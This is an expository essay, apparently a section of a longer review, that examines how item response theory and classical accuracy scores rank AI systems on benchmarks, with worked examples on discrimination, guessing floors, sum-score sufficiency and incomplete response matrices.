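The 2PL curve rises from 0 to 1 in a single smooth S-shape, symmetrical around b, but real items may behave differently. Suppose systems of moderate ability find a shortcut that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and only the strongest systems work the problem out properly. The true curve then rises to 0.6, levels off and rises again. No choice of difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling can reproduce the level stretch in the middle.

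Setting the floor also takes more care than using the usual value of one divided by the number of options. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* defines the floor as the chance that a minimally capable system succeeds, including success that doesn't depend on knowledge. If two of four options are obviously wrong, that chance is nearer to 0.5 than to 0.25.

This is probably the least serious of the four assumptions, because analysts can change the curve and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues mention the probit curve, which uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic function. Nonparametric methods such as Mokken scaling require only that the curves do not fall as ability rises.

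### A scale with no natural zero or unit

As Rasch wrote his model, the odds of a correct answer are the examinee's ability multiplied by the item's easiness, so an ability of 3 and an easiness of 1 give odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Doubling every ability and halving every easiness leaves all the odds the same, so we can't tell from any data which set of numbers is right. Rasch suggested choosing one item as the standard and giving it an easiness of 1, which makes an examinee's ability equal to its odds of solving that item.

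The θ scale is the logarithm of Rasch's, so doubling on his scale becomes adding a constant on this one, and the zero is therefore arbitrary. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1. Each one-unit increase in ability minus difficulty (a "logit") then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. In the 2PL the unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying all the abilities and difficulties by a positive constant and dividing the discriminations by it leaves the predictions unchanged.

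The usual convention sets the scale's zero and unit by giving the calibrating group a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the numbers depend on which systems are in the group. Suppose a system has θ = 1, an item has b = 0 and a = 1, and a newer, more uniform group of systems has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale. Recalibrating on the newer group changes the system's ability to (1 − 0.8)/0.5 = 0.4, the item's difficulty to −1.6 and its discrimination to 0.5. The system's chance of answering the item correctly is still σ(0.5 × 2.0) = 0.73, because neither the system nor the item has changed. Since the zero and unit are conventions, θ = 0 doesn't mean "no ability" and θ = 2 doesn't mean "twice as able as θ = 1".

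### What 0.7 means when the answer never changes

A deterministic system's chance of answering an item correctly is either 0 or 1, but an IRT model may put that chance at 0.7.

Psychologists have faced the same puzzle with people. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, discussed two interpretations of the probability. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates them with an imaginary John, who has a probability of 0.7 of answering "2 + 2" correctly. On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, the chance lies within John, who would sometimes answer correctly and sometimes incorrectly. On the random sampling interpretation, 70% of people with John's level of intelligence always answer correctly, the other 30% never do, and 0.7 is the probability of drawing someone from the 70%.

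Only the random sampling interpretation makes sense for a deterministic machine, so a probability of 0.7 means that 70% of systems with the same ability solve the item. Determinism is not an objection to using IRT. Rasch noted that physicists use probabilities in thermodynamics whatever they believe about causation, and that choosing a probabilistic model does not imply any view on whether answers are causally determined.

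The population is hard to define. A school survey can sample from all the 15-year-olds in a country, but a leaderboard contains whatever systems developers chose to submit. Suppose ten systems have the same ability and seven of them solve an item. If someone then submits ten near-copies of one that fails, the proportion solving the item drops from 0.7 to 0.35, although every original system answers as before.

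The choice of interpretation also affects how analysts fit the model. Under the stochastic subject interpretation, they treat each ability as a fixed unknown and look for the abilities and item parameters that together make the response matrix most probable. Under random sampling, they estimate the distribution of ability in the population and average over it. According to Chen and colleagues, Holland's discussion suggests that random sampling may be the more solid foundation for statistical inference. The two methods give similar results when there are many examinees and items.

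### When the system does vary

A language model that samples its words can have a real 0.7 probability of answering an item correctly, so both interpretations apply to it, but they need not agree. In *Local homogeneity in latent trait models*, Ellis and van den Wollenberg (1993) call it "local homogeneity" when each examinee's own probabilities match those of the IRT model, and they note that ordinary IRT models do not imply it. Borsboom and colleagues consider local homogeneity untestable in people, because testing it would require the repeated questioning that Lazarsfeld imagined for Mr. Brown.

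With a machine, an evaluator can check whether the fitted curves match the system's own chances of success by running each item many times. Suppose the curves give a system a 0.7 chance on each of ten items, and the evaluator runs each item 100 times. If the system succeeds about 70 times on every item, its own chances match the curves. If it always solves seven of the items and never solves the other three, the curves predict its total correctly but are wrong about every item. The second pattern can occur even when sampling is switched on. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to detect non-random decisions in language models and reports evidence of them, though from only two tasks.

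Many systems also assign a probability to each answer option. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tested 13 language models on multiple-choice questions and recorded, among other measures, whether the most probable option was correct and what probability the system assigned to the correct option. A system can assign the correct option a probability of 0.7 and still give the same answer every time. This 0.7 comes from the system's output on one item, whereas the IRT model predicts its probability from θ and the item parameters.

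Such probabilities can make calibration more precise. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found that uncertainty in item parameters was smallest when calibrating from probabilities alone and largest when calibrating from right-or-wrong marks alone. The comparison assumes that probabilities and marks have the same average at a given ability. Greedy decoding can break that assumption, because it can turn a 0.6 probability of success into certain success.

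### Is ability a cause of the answers or a summary of them?

Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who uses IRT is committed to ability being real. They argue that IRT makes little sense if θ is just a convenient summary of the answers, even though analysts calculate θ from those answers.

One of their arguments concerns whether a measured trait causes the scores or summarises them. People who are dominant tend to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader", so psychologists treat dominance as the cause of the answers. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is a summary of income, education and neighbourhood, so a raise in salary increases it. An index that averages a system's coding score, mathematics score and speed is like socioeconomic status, because faster chips would raise the index, which has no effect on speed itself. IRT models, like the dominance example,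 treat ability as the cause of the answers. Borsboom (2006) similarly argues that principal components, a common way to condense many scores into a few, can't have caused the scores because they depend on them.

Borsboom and colleagues also argue that if ability were only a weighted sum of answers, every set of items would define a different ability. It would then be meaningless to compare two examinees on one scale if they had answered different items. An analyst also could not be wrong to rank one examinee above another, because there would be no true order.

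One could reply that θ is just a tool for prediction. Borsboom and colleagues object that nothing would then justify one way of weighting the items over another. This objection is less convincing for benchmarks, because an analyst can hide part of the response matrix, try several weightings and keep the one that best predicts the hidden answers, without assuming that θ is real.

An item response model can fit the data well even when its assumptions about ability are false. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as test answers. The Rasch model fitted the data perfectly, although no ability was involved. They also cite a proof that a model with one continuous factor and a model with two distinct classes of examinee can produce the same means, variances and correlations. Those statistics alone could not show whether language models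 vary smoothly in ability or fall into two classes, such as systems trained to reason at length and all the others.

The same question arises for the true score of classical test theory. In *Latent variables*, a chapter of his 2005 book *Measuring the Mind*, Borsboom objects that the true score depends entirely on the test and so fails to represent the attribute that the test is meant to measure, though he later co-authored Sijtsma and colleagues' defence of sum scores. Truong and Koyejo apply the debate to the statement that GPT-4 has a reasoning ability of 2.3 logits. A classical theorist takes this to describe an average over many similar tests, while a realist about IRT takes it to describe a capacity that GPT-4 possesses. On a third interpretation, the network one, skills affect one another directly and the 2.3 only summarises their state. The same response matrix may be compatible with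 all three.

### From differences between systems to the workings of one

Borsboom and colleagues argue that IRT explains differences between examinees, not what happens inside any one of them. Even a realist about ability should therefore hesitate to write that a system failed a proof because its reasoning ability was too low. They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account of how he reached the answer doesn't mention his intelligence. An account of an agent repairing software would likewise mention the files it read and the tests it ran, but not its θ. Two agents with equal θ may also work differently, one by finding the fault and the other by recalling a published fix.

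The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if ability is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each examinee. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger had spelled out the strong assumptions behind such models. Peter Molenaar and colleagues showed how strong these assumptions are by simulating people with different internal structures, with one factor for some, two for others and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

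Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height, which works the same way within a person as between people. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a high shelf just as a taller person could. Researchers might run a similar check on a machine learning system by saving copies of it during training and seeing whether it learns to solve items in the order of difficulty estimated from other systems. If it did, differences between systems would be some guide to changes within one. Finding the mechanism would still take experiments on the system itself.

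### Two theories of capability

In *Position*, an ICML paper, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that evaluators have already taken a side in such disputes, usually without saying so. Reporting accuracy means adopting CTT, in which capability is average performance on a set of questions. Fitting an IRT model means defining capability as the hidden quantity that generates the answers. They also describe models in which an examinee has or lacks particular skills, and models that use response time. Response time gives some information about human deliberation, but a machine's delay may come from its hardware or the network, so they suggest measuring computation instead.

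Their main complaint is that these theories treat departures from ability as random noise, whereas a machine's performance shifts systematically with its prompt, settings and context. They therefore add terms to the classical equation:

score on item i = θᵢ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the system's capability on that item and εᵢ is random error. If a system would average 0.80 over all natural wordings of a question but scores 0.15 lower on the benchmark's wording, repeated runs of that wording will average about 0.65, not 0.80. Jo and Wilson assume that the wording effects average to zero over all natural wordings. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, often written by the same few people, so its items don't sample those wordings independently.

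Jo and Wilson say that AI systems violate the assumptions of CTT. This claim is too strong if the true score is an average over reruns of one fixed configuration, because the errors then average to zero by definition and the wording effect is part of the true score. However, inferring a broader capability from that true score is not justified. Their IRT model also adds the wording effect outside the logistic function, so a probability of 0.95 and an effect of 0.10 give an impossible probability of 1.05. Placing the effect inside the function would avoid this.

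### Seven systems on eight tasks

Jo and Wilson compared the theories by testing seven small open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four tasks from LMEntry, which covers elementary language skills such as finding a rhyme, and four from BIG-Bench Hard, including one on recognizing sarcasm. They presented each question in 20 versions, varying the format and, where relevant, the order of the options.

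Accuracy on the original version differed from the average over the new versions by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction depending on the system and the task. On a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each scored higher than a larger model from the same family on the original wording, but lower on average over the versions. A preliminary test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found smaller differences, of up to about eight points on a film recommendation task and somewhat more on GPQA.

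CTT and IRT generally ranked the seven systems in the same order, but IRT used fewer questions and separated some systems that CTT could not. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower θ on the sarcasm task, which Jo and Wilson attribute to that task's easier questions. However, they set the mean of the ability scale to 0 and its variance to 1. If they calibrated each task separately, the two θ values only show how far the model was above or below the other six on each task.

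The sharper separation may also be overstated. The CTT analysis resampled whole questions, so it allowed for the similarity between answers to 20 versions of one question. The IRT formulas treat the 20 answers as independent once ability and the item parameters are known. If a system tends to get all the versions right or all of them wrong, its θ will look more precise than it is, by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5. The saving in questions also does not account for the work of calibrating the items beforehand.

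Two other analyses used the same answers to estimate skills. The first assumed that a system could do badly at film recommendation only because of weak social reasoning. The second assumed that weak world knowledge could also be a cause, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. The difference came entirely from these assumptions about which skills film recommendation requires.

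### The Evaluation Card and an objection

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card with four entries:

- what a higher score means;
- whether the tasks have a structure, such as a set of skills that different items require;
- which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over and which stayed fixed;
- whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories of capability.

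In the third entry for their own study, they would state that they varied the wording but kept the settings fixed and used no long prior conversations.

Jo and Wilson argue that using a benchmark involves deciding which variation is meaningful and which is noise, even if the benchmark is only an engineering heuristic. They anticipate the objection that developers want a quick, standard number that helps them improve a system, that accuracy is easy to compute and explain, and that it doesn't matter exactly what the number measures as long as it tracks later performance or developers' own impressions. They accept such benchmarks as legitimate, but reply that stating the decision need not slow anyone down and reduces misunderstanding when others reuse the score. They give a similar answer to people who care only about predicting results in real use. Prediction may be the final test, they say,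 but an explicit theory makes clear what a score is supposed to predict.

The reply is more convincing for published scores than for internal ones. A developer who checks every night whether a new version scores higher on the same items with the same prompt probably doesn't need the card. But if the company then advertises the result as a measure of reasoning, readers need the information the card would contain.

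## When do the two theories rank systems in the same order?

Readers mostly use published scores to decide which of several systems is best, so the choice between accuracy and θ matters most when the two produce different orders. Accuracy can be misleading if systems answer different items, because one system may have had easier questions. When every system answers every item, whether the order changes depends on which IRT model the analyst fits.

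### Why the Rasch model keeps the accuracy ranking

In the small response matrix of systems A to D, B and C each solved three of the five items, but not the same three. A Rasch model still gives them the same ability.

Suppose two items have difficulties 0 and 2, and a system with ability θ solves exactly one of them. The odds of success are e^θ on the easy item and e^(θ−2) on the hard one, so the system is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to solve only the easy item as only the hard one. This ratio doesn't depend on θ. Among systems that solve exactly one of the two, both weak and strong systems solve the easy one 88% of the time, so knowing which item a system solved gives us no further information about its ability.

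The same thing happens with any number of items. Write xⱼ for the answer to item j, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Because of local independence we can multiply the probabilities, which gives the likelihood of a whole row of answers:

L(θ) = exp(θΣxⱼ − Σxⱼbⱼ) / Π(1 + exp(θ − bⱼ))

In the log-likelihood, the answers and θ appear together only in the term θΣxⱼ, which contains the sum score. The term Σxⱼbⱼ depends on which items the system solved, but it changes the likelihood by the same factor at every θ, so it can't move the peak. The sum score is therefore a sufficient statistic for θ. The likelihood peaks where the expected sum score equals the actual one, ΣPⱼ(θ) = Σxⱼ. The expected score rises with θ, so a higher sum score always gives a higher estimate.

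The converse also holds. Sijtsma and colleagues recount that Fischer derived the Rasch model by requiring the sum score to be sufficient and assuming a single ability, local independence and smoothly rising curves.

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a model to about 80 language models that answered questions in English and 13 other languages. Within each set of questions, the rank correlation between accuracy and θ was 0.9999, and the difference from 1 presumably comes from the numerical fitting. The paper used IRT to compare results between question sets of unequal difficulty.

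### How discrimination can reverse the order

In the 2PL each answer enters the likelihood multiplied by its item's discrimination, so the term θΣxⱼ becomes θΣaⱼxⱼ. The peak now lies where

Σaⱼxⱼ = ΣaⱼPⱼ(θ)

The right side again rises with θ, so if we know the item parameters, the ranking follows the weighted score Σaⱼxⱼ. Systems B and C both solved item 1. B also solved items 2 and 3, and C solved items 4 and 5, so C outranks B if a₄ + a₅ is larger than a₂ + a₃.

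Weighting items by discrimination can even reverse a clear lead. Suppose four items have discriminations 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and system E solves the first three while system F solves only the last. E leads by 3 to 1 on the number of items solved, but F leads by 2 to 1.5 on the weighted score.

| | Answers | Sum score | Weighted score | θ if every b = 0 | θ if the last item has b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
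| System E | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.21 | −2.79 |
| System F | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.21 | −2.25 |

F ranks above E even though its sum score is a third of E's. When all the difficulties are 0, increasing θ from −1 to 1 raises the chance of success from 12% to 88% on the last item, but only from 38% to 62% on each of the others. The last item separates systems better, so F's success on it outweighs E's three successes on the others.

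A reversal like this is less likely on a long benchmark. Items that both systems solve, or both miss, don't affect which system ranks higher. Suppose system A solves 60 items that system B misses, and B solves 40 that A misses. The 2PL model ranks B higher only if the average discrimination of B's 40 items is more than 1.5 times that of A's 60. If the counts are 60 and 59, a 2% difference is enough. 2PL and accuracy rankings should therefore differ mainly among systems with nearly equal scores.

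### Hard questions earn no extra credit

When all systems answer the same items, item difficulty has no effect on the 1PL or 2PL ranking, because the difficulty parameter b does not appear in Σxⱼ or Σaⱼxⱼ, the sums that determine those rankings. Many people believe that IRT rewards a system for solving hard items, but in this case it does not. Difficulty does matter in an adaptive test, which gives different systems different items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses such a test, and correctly lists as an advantage over accuracy that correct answers to easy and hard items affect the ability estimate differently.

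As the last column of the table shows, making the last item very easy lowers both estimates, but F, which solved only that easiest item, still outranks E. Solving a hard item is more impressive than solving an easy one, but a system that solved the hard item instead of the easy one also failed the easy one, and that failure is just as damaging. The two effects cancel exactly for the logistic curve, though not for every other curve.

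Hard items can still count for more if they have higher discriminations, but sometimes they have lower ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a neural network called PSN-IRT to fit a 4PL model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Items from GPQA Diamond were harder on average than items from MATH, a set of competition problems (b = 0.19 against −0.24), but their average discrimination was lower (0.86 against 1.58). If we ignore floors and ceilings, a success on a typical GPQA item counts for about half as much as one on a typical MATH item. Very easy items also tended to have low discriminations.

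Individual items differed far more in discrimination. A word problem about the price of gelato in lire and dollars had a discrimination of 2.62, and a question about what a girl does in her yard had one of 0.004, yet the sum score gives both the same weight.

### The 3PL discount for lucky guesses

Difficulty does matter once the IRT model includes a guessing floor c. The weight of a correct answer becomes

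a / (1 + c·exp(−a(θ − b)))

This has a simple interpretation. Suppose a system either knows the answer, with probability S = σ(a(θ − b)), or guesses and is right with probability c. Its total chance of success is P = S + (1 − S)c, and the share of its successes that come from knowledge is S/P. The 3PL weight is exactly a × S/P. For an item with a = 2 and c = 0.25, it falls quickly as the item gets harder relative to the system:

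| Difficulty minus ability (b − θ) | Weight of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the system has a 26% chance of success, nearly all of it from guessing, so a correct answer barely changes the estimate. The system therefore gets less credit for succeeding on a hard item than on an easier one.

The weights also depend on θ, which the analyst is trying to estimate. An item can count fully for a strong system and hardly at all for a weak one, so no fixed set of weights can be used to rank every system. Lord (1967), in *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test*, worked out optimum scoring weights under this model for a real exam.

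*Comment on 3PL IRT Adjustment for Guessing* (Chiu and Camilli, 2013) points out that this correction for guessing is implicit in the model and may raise questions of fairness. A specialised system that really can solve a few very hard items would lose most of the credit for them. With a machine, the evaluator can at least shuffle the answer options and ask again to check whether it was guessing.

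### What a higher sum score implies when the curves are unknown

Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, proved a result that does not require known item parameters or logistic curves. It assumes right-or-wrong items, one ability, local independence and a probability of a correct answer that never falls as ability rises. Under these assumptions, for any two sum scores, such as 3 and 1, the probability of the higher score divided by that of the lower score never falls as ability rises. *A note on monotone likelihood ratio of the total score variable* later gave an elementary proof and corrected flaws in another proof from 1994.

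It follows that systems with a higher sum score are *stochastically* higher in ability. If we group systems by sum score, a group with a higher score has at least as large a share of systems above any threshold on the θ scale as a group with a lower score.

Grayson's result is about groups of systems with the same sum score, so it does not contradict the case of E and F. Suppose half of all systems are strong (θ = 1) and half are weak (θ = −1), and all of them take the four items above, each with b = 0.

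| Sum score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strong systems | 3% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 97% |

Someone who sees only the sum scores should clearly bet on a system with a 3 over a system with a 1. Someone who also sees the individual answers can sometimes make a better bet. Among systems with F's answers, 62% are strong, compared with 38% of systems with E's answers. But only 15% of systems with a sum score of 1 have F's answers, so systems with a 3 are still more likely to be strong overall.

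Benchmarks will not always meet even these conditions, since a wrong answer key can make an item's curve fall. Sijtsma and colleagues describe a theorem by William Stout that covers some of these cases. As the number of items grows, the percentile ranks of the sum score converge on those of ability as long as the average curve keeps rising, even if single curves fall in places. For items with partial credit, Grayson's ordering is only approximate, although the errors between neighbouring scores were mostly small in simulations.

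### The dispute over the sum score

Psychologists have argued about how much to rely on such results. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, say that adding up item scores is itself a strict statistical model, in which every item is equally related to the ability and equally noisy. They say researchers who use it should therefore produce the same evidence for it as for any other model.

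McNeish and Wolf's main example uses 301 students' results on six short tests, three of verbal skill and three of speed. One student scored 5, 6 and 4 on the verbal tests and 3, 5 and 5 on the speed tests. Another scored 2, 3 and 1 on the verbal tests and 5, 10 and 7 on the speed tests. Both total 28. McNeish and Wolf also fitted a model with one common factor, which weights each test by how closely it relates to that factor. Under this model, the first student scored 1.43 standard deviations above average and the second 0.88 below. Across all the students, the total scores and factor scores had a correlation of 0.87. McNeish and Wolf warn that differences between the two remain notable until the correlation exceeds about 0.99.

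The example is weaker evidence against equal weights than it first appears. The one-factor model fitted the data badly, and McNeish and Wolf show that two factors, one verbal and one for speed, fit much better. The second student was fast but had weak verbal skills, which a reader could not tell from either 28 or −0.88. Within each factor the tests had similar weights, and plain sums accounted for 99% and 96% of the variance in the weighted scores. The mistake was combining two abilities in one number, which weighting the tests differently did not correct.

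Sijtsma and colleagues defend the sum score partly with Grayson's result, which does not require items to be equally related to the ability. They also argue that optimal weights are optimal only if the analyst knows the curves exactly, which never happens in practice. To test this, they simulated data from a 2PL, estimated each person's θ from those data, and checked whether the estimate or the sum score correlated better with the true θ. In many conditions, the sum score correlated better in most samples. In the others, the estimated θ was never much better. When the true curves were not logistic, the sum score was often much better.

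That is strong evidence against assuming that θ must be the better score, but it isn't only about rankings. An ordinary correlation also depends on the spacing between scores, and a few wild estimates at the extremes can lower it.

Replying to two critics of the sum score, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom note that neither really disputes the ordering result. The disagreement is about how researchers will use it. In *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, McNeish worries that they will add up items without checking anything, and he cites a review in which only 2% of 288 health psychology scales came with evidence of validity. Sijtsma and colleagues agree that in many cases researchers should first show that an IRT model fits. They add that such models usually fit poorly when researchers test the assumptions seriously, so some misfit has to be tolerated.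 The same worry applies to benchmarks, because nobody can check whether an IRT model fits when a leaderboard publishes only total scores.

In their reply, they also argue for equal weights on grounds of transparency. With unequal weights, examinees can't know in advance which items will count most, and telling them could change how they prepare, which would make the weights invalid. Developers of machine learning systems might respond similarly. A company that knew 50 items carried most of the weight could train its system on similar ones.

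### Same order, different gaps

Two scales can rank systems in the same order but space them differently. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, showed that the relation between score and ability is not simple and depends on the items' difficulties and intercorrelations. The table gives the Rasch estimate of ability for four accuracies on two imaginary benchmarks. Every item in the first benchmark has difficulty b = 0, while in the second, half the items have b = −2 and half have b = 2.

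| Accuracy | θ on the first benchmark | θ on the second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.91 |

An increase in accuracy from 90% to 99% is similar in size to one from 50% to 60%. On the first benchmark's θ scale, however, it is almost six times as large, and on the other benchmark's scale it is less than three times as large.

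The choice of scale can affect claims about progress. Suppose three successive versions of a system score 80%, 90% and 95% on the first benchmark. Accuracy rises by 10 points and then 5, so progress seems to be slowing sharply. θ rises by 0.81 and then 0.75, so progress looks almost steady. Neither description is uniquely correct, because the spacing of θ comes from the assumption that the curves are logistic. An analyst could stretch the θ scale unevenly, change the shape of the curves to match, and fit the data equally well.

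The θ scale spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, but the standard error of θ also grows there. With 100 items of difficulty 0, it is about 0.2 for a system that scores 50% and 1.0 for one that scores 99%. A system that solves every item has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of θ.

In practice, the two scales can be close to proportional. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the ordinary correlation between accuracy and θ, which depends on spacing, averaged 0.996. Sijtsma and colleagues point out that the curve linking θ to the expected score is often nearly straight in the middle and bends mainly at the ends.

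### Agreement on real benchmarks

The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally, which is often unrealistic for language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares the fit of the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL on translated versions of MMLU and of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The 2PL fitted better than the 1PL in every language and subject listed, while the 3PL added little. On the English mathematics problems, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the fitted model gave to the observed answers rose from 0.66 with the 1PL to 0.68 with the 2PL. Part of this small improvement is automatic, because the 2PL has more parameters and the models were tested on the same data used to fit them. Even so, the two theories' rankings could differ.

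The two theories usually rank systems in nearly the same order. Jo and Wilson found generally the same order for their seven systems under both theories. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 3,000 language models with complete answers and calibrated the items with a 3PL model. The correlation between accuracy and θ was 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.96 on HellaSwag, where systems choose the most likely continuation of a scene.

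Even so, between 23% and 31% of the systems moved by more than ten places, depending on the benchmark. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that θ makes finer distinctions than accuracy. But ten places is only a third of one percent of a list of 3,000. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and so at most 1,320 sum scores, which means many systems must be tied. Any method that breaks these ties will change the ranking, whether or not it breaks them correctly.

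*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a larger gap between the two rankings of 61 system configurations. The rank correlation between the raw failure rate and IRT ability was about 0.81, and 43% of the configurations moved by at least ten places. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two measures handle language, rather than from how they weight items. The raw rate pooled all the languages, while the IRT model estimated a general ability and a separate adjustment for each system in each language. When the study compared rankings within one language, with that adjustment included, the two measures agreed much more closely. The pooled rate made Grok models look worse than their IRT ability did, and mostly made GPT and Gemini models look better.

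When the two theories rank systems differently, we need an outside standard to judge which ranking is better. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, accuracy rankings had the higher correlation internally, at 0.866 on average, but IRT rankings carried over more consistently to ten other benchmarks, including tests of expert preference and safety. The researchers had also used factor analysis to remove some of their 1,100 questions, which improved the IRT results, so some of IRT's advantage may come from removing questions.

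Zhou and colleagues used human preferences as their standard, combining two public leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the seven strongest systems, using all the items gave a τ of 0.24, which corresponds to 13 of 21 pairs in the same order. Using only the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an item locates ability, raised τ to 0.90, or 20 of 21 pairs. When the comparison included weaker systems, the number of pairs in the same order rose from 37 to 38 out of 45.

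The improvement among the strong systems is striking, but there were only seven of them, and Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing items. The result is also evidence for selecting better items, not for replacing the sum score with θ on the same items. More elaborate IRT models did not consistently predict held-out answers better. Fitted by maximum likelihood, a standard method, the 1PL predicted 72.2% of the answers correctly and the 4PL 72.1%. Fitted with the neural network, they predicted 79.5% and 80.0%.

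Choosing the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination worked much less well, because those items separated strong systems from weak ones but gave the strong systems practically the same score. Items that every strong system solves don't affect the order of those systems, however much weight the 2PL gives them, so the order at the top depends on the other items.

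## What does item-level modelling gain when systems answer different or fewer questions?

When every system answers every item, accuracy and θ usually produce nearly the same ranking. But most real evaluation records have large gaps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 133 benchmarks in which 23% of the system-benchmark pairs have a reported score. In Batzner and colleagues' repository, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues found item-level results for 15% of the system-benchmark pairs, and 59% of pairs of systems had no benchmark in common. Other gaps are deliberate, because evaluators can save money by giving each new system only some of the items.

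### Why averages mislead

Kang (2026) gives an example in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*. System A has an ability of 2.0 and answers only hard items, with a difficulty of 1.0. System B has an ability of −0.5 and answers only easy items, with a difficulty of −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so if a = 1, both have a 73% chance of answering each item correctly. Their expected accuracies are therefore equal, although their abilities differ by 2.5 units.

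Missing results do less harm if they are missing at random, because each system's average is then a noisy but unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole benchmark. In practice, which results are missing often depends on difficulty, for instance when a developer publishes results only for the benchmarks on which its product does well.

### Putting systems on one scale

An IRT model can use an incomplete response matrix directly. The likelihood is a product over the cells that contain an answer:

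L = Π Pₛⱼ^xₛⱼ × (1 − Pₛⱼ)^(1 − xₛⱼ)

Here xₛⱼ is system s's answer to item j, and Pₛⱼ is its chance of success. An empty cell contributes nothing, so the analyst doesn't have to fill it in.

This alone can't separate Kang's two systems. If we add 2.5 to B's ability and to the difficulties of all its items, every probability stays the same, so the model fits the data just as well if A and B are equally able. Comparing them requires a link between the two halves of the matrix. Suppose a third system, C, answers both sets and solves 50% of the hard items and 92% of the easy ones. Its log-odds of success are 0 on the hard set and about 2.5 on the easy set, so the hard set is about 2.5 units more difficult. A and B have the same log-odds on their own sets, so A must be about 2.5 units more able than B.

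With 100 items in each set, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, and nearly two thirds of the error variance comes from C's answers. More linking systems would make the estimate more precise, but they could still bias it. For example, if C had trained on the easy items, those items would look easier than they are, and A's lead over B would look too large.

Shared items can also provide the link. If A and B had 20 items in common, an analyst could use those items to compare the two systems directly and to place their other items on the same scale. Exam boards do this by including an "anchor test" of common questions in different versions of an exam.

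Li and colleagues linked items through shared systems on a much larger scale. They split each benchmark into 6 to 50 sets of items and calibrated each set separately to make the calculations manageable. Every system had answered every item, so they could align the sets by matching the mean and spread of the systems' estimated abilities across sets.

Linking does not correct for every kind of missing data. If a developer runs a benchmark, sees a bad score and withholds it, the remaining results overstate the system's ability, and the likelihood does not account for the withheld score.

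### Kang's simulation

Kang simulated four evaluations with known true abilities and compared ranking by average score with ranking by a 2PL model. The table gives each method's mean rank correlation with the true order over 20 repetitions. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the difficulty gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest items.

| Simulated evaluation | Cells filled | Difficulty gap | Average score | 2PL |
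|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models on GLUE | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs in hospitals | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In each incomplete matrix, Kang included a mediocre examinee that was given only easy items and an excellent one that was given mainly hard items. For the security products, the correlation of 0.809 was the same in every repetition, so the error came from which products faced which attacks, and more trials would not have corrected it.

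A larger simulation varied the share of missing cells and the difficulty gap separately. When difficulty affected which cells were missing, the average score's correlation with the truth fell to 0.24 with 70% of the cells missing and a gap of 5 units. When cells were missing at random, this correlation never fell below 0.77. The 2PL's correlation with the truth stayed at 0.993 or above throughout.

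The simulation favours the 2PL, as Kang acknowledges, because a 2PL generated the data. Each simulated examinee had one ability, and its answers were independent once that ability was known. Each filled cell also contained at least 100 trials, whereas most benchmarks record one answer per cell. Kang compared the 2PL only with an unadjusted average, although a simple regression with an effect for each system and each item would also have adjusted for item difficulty. The results are good evidence that averages need adjustment, but not that this requires an IRT model.

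### Incomplete matrices in practice

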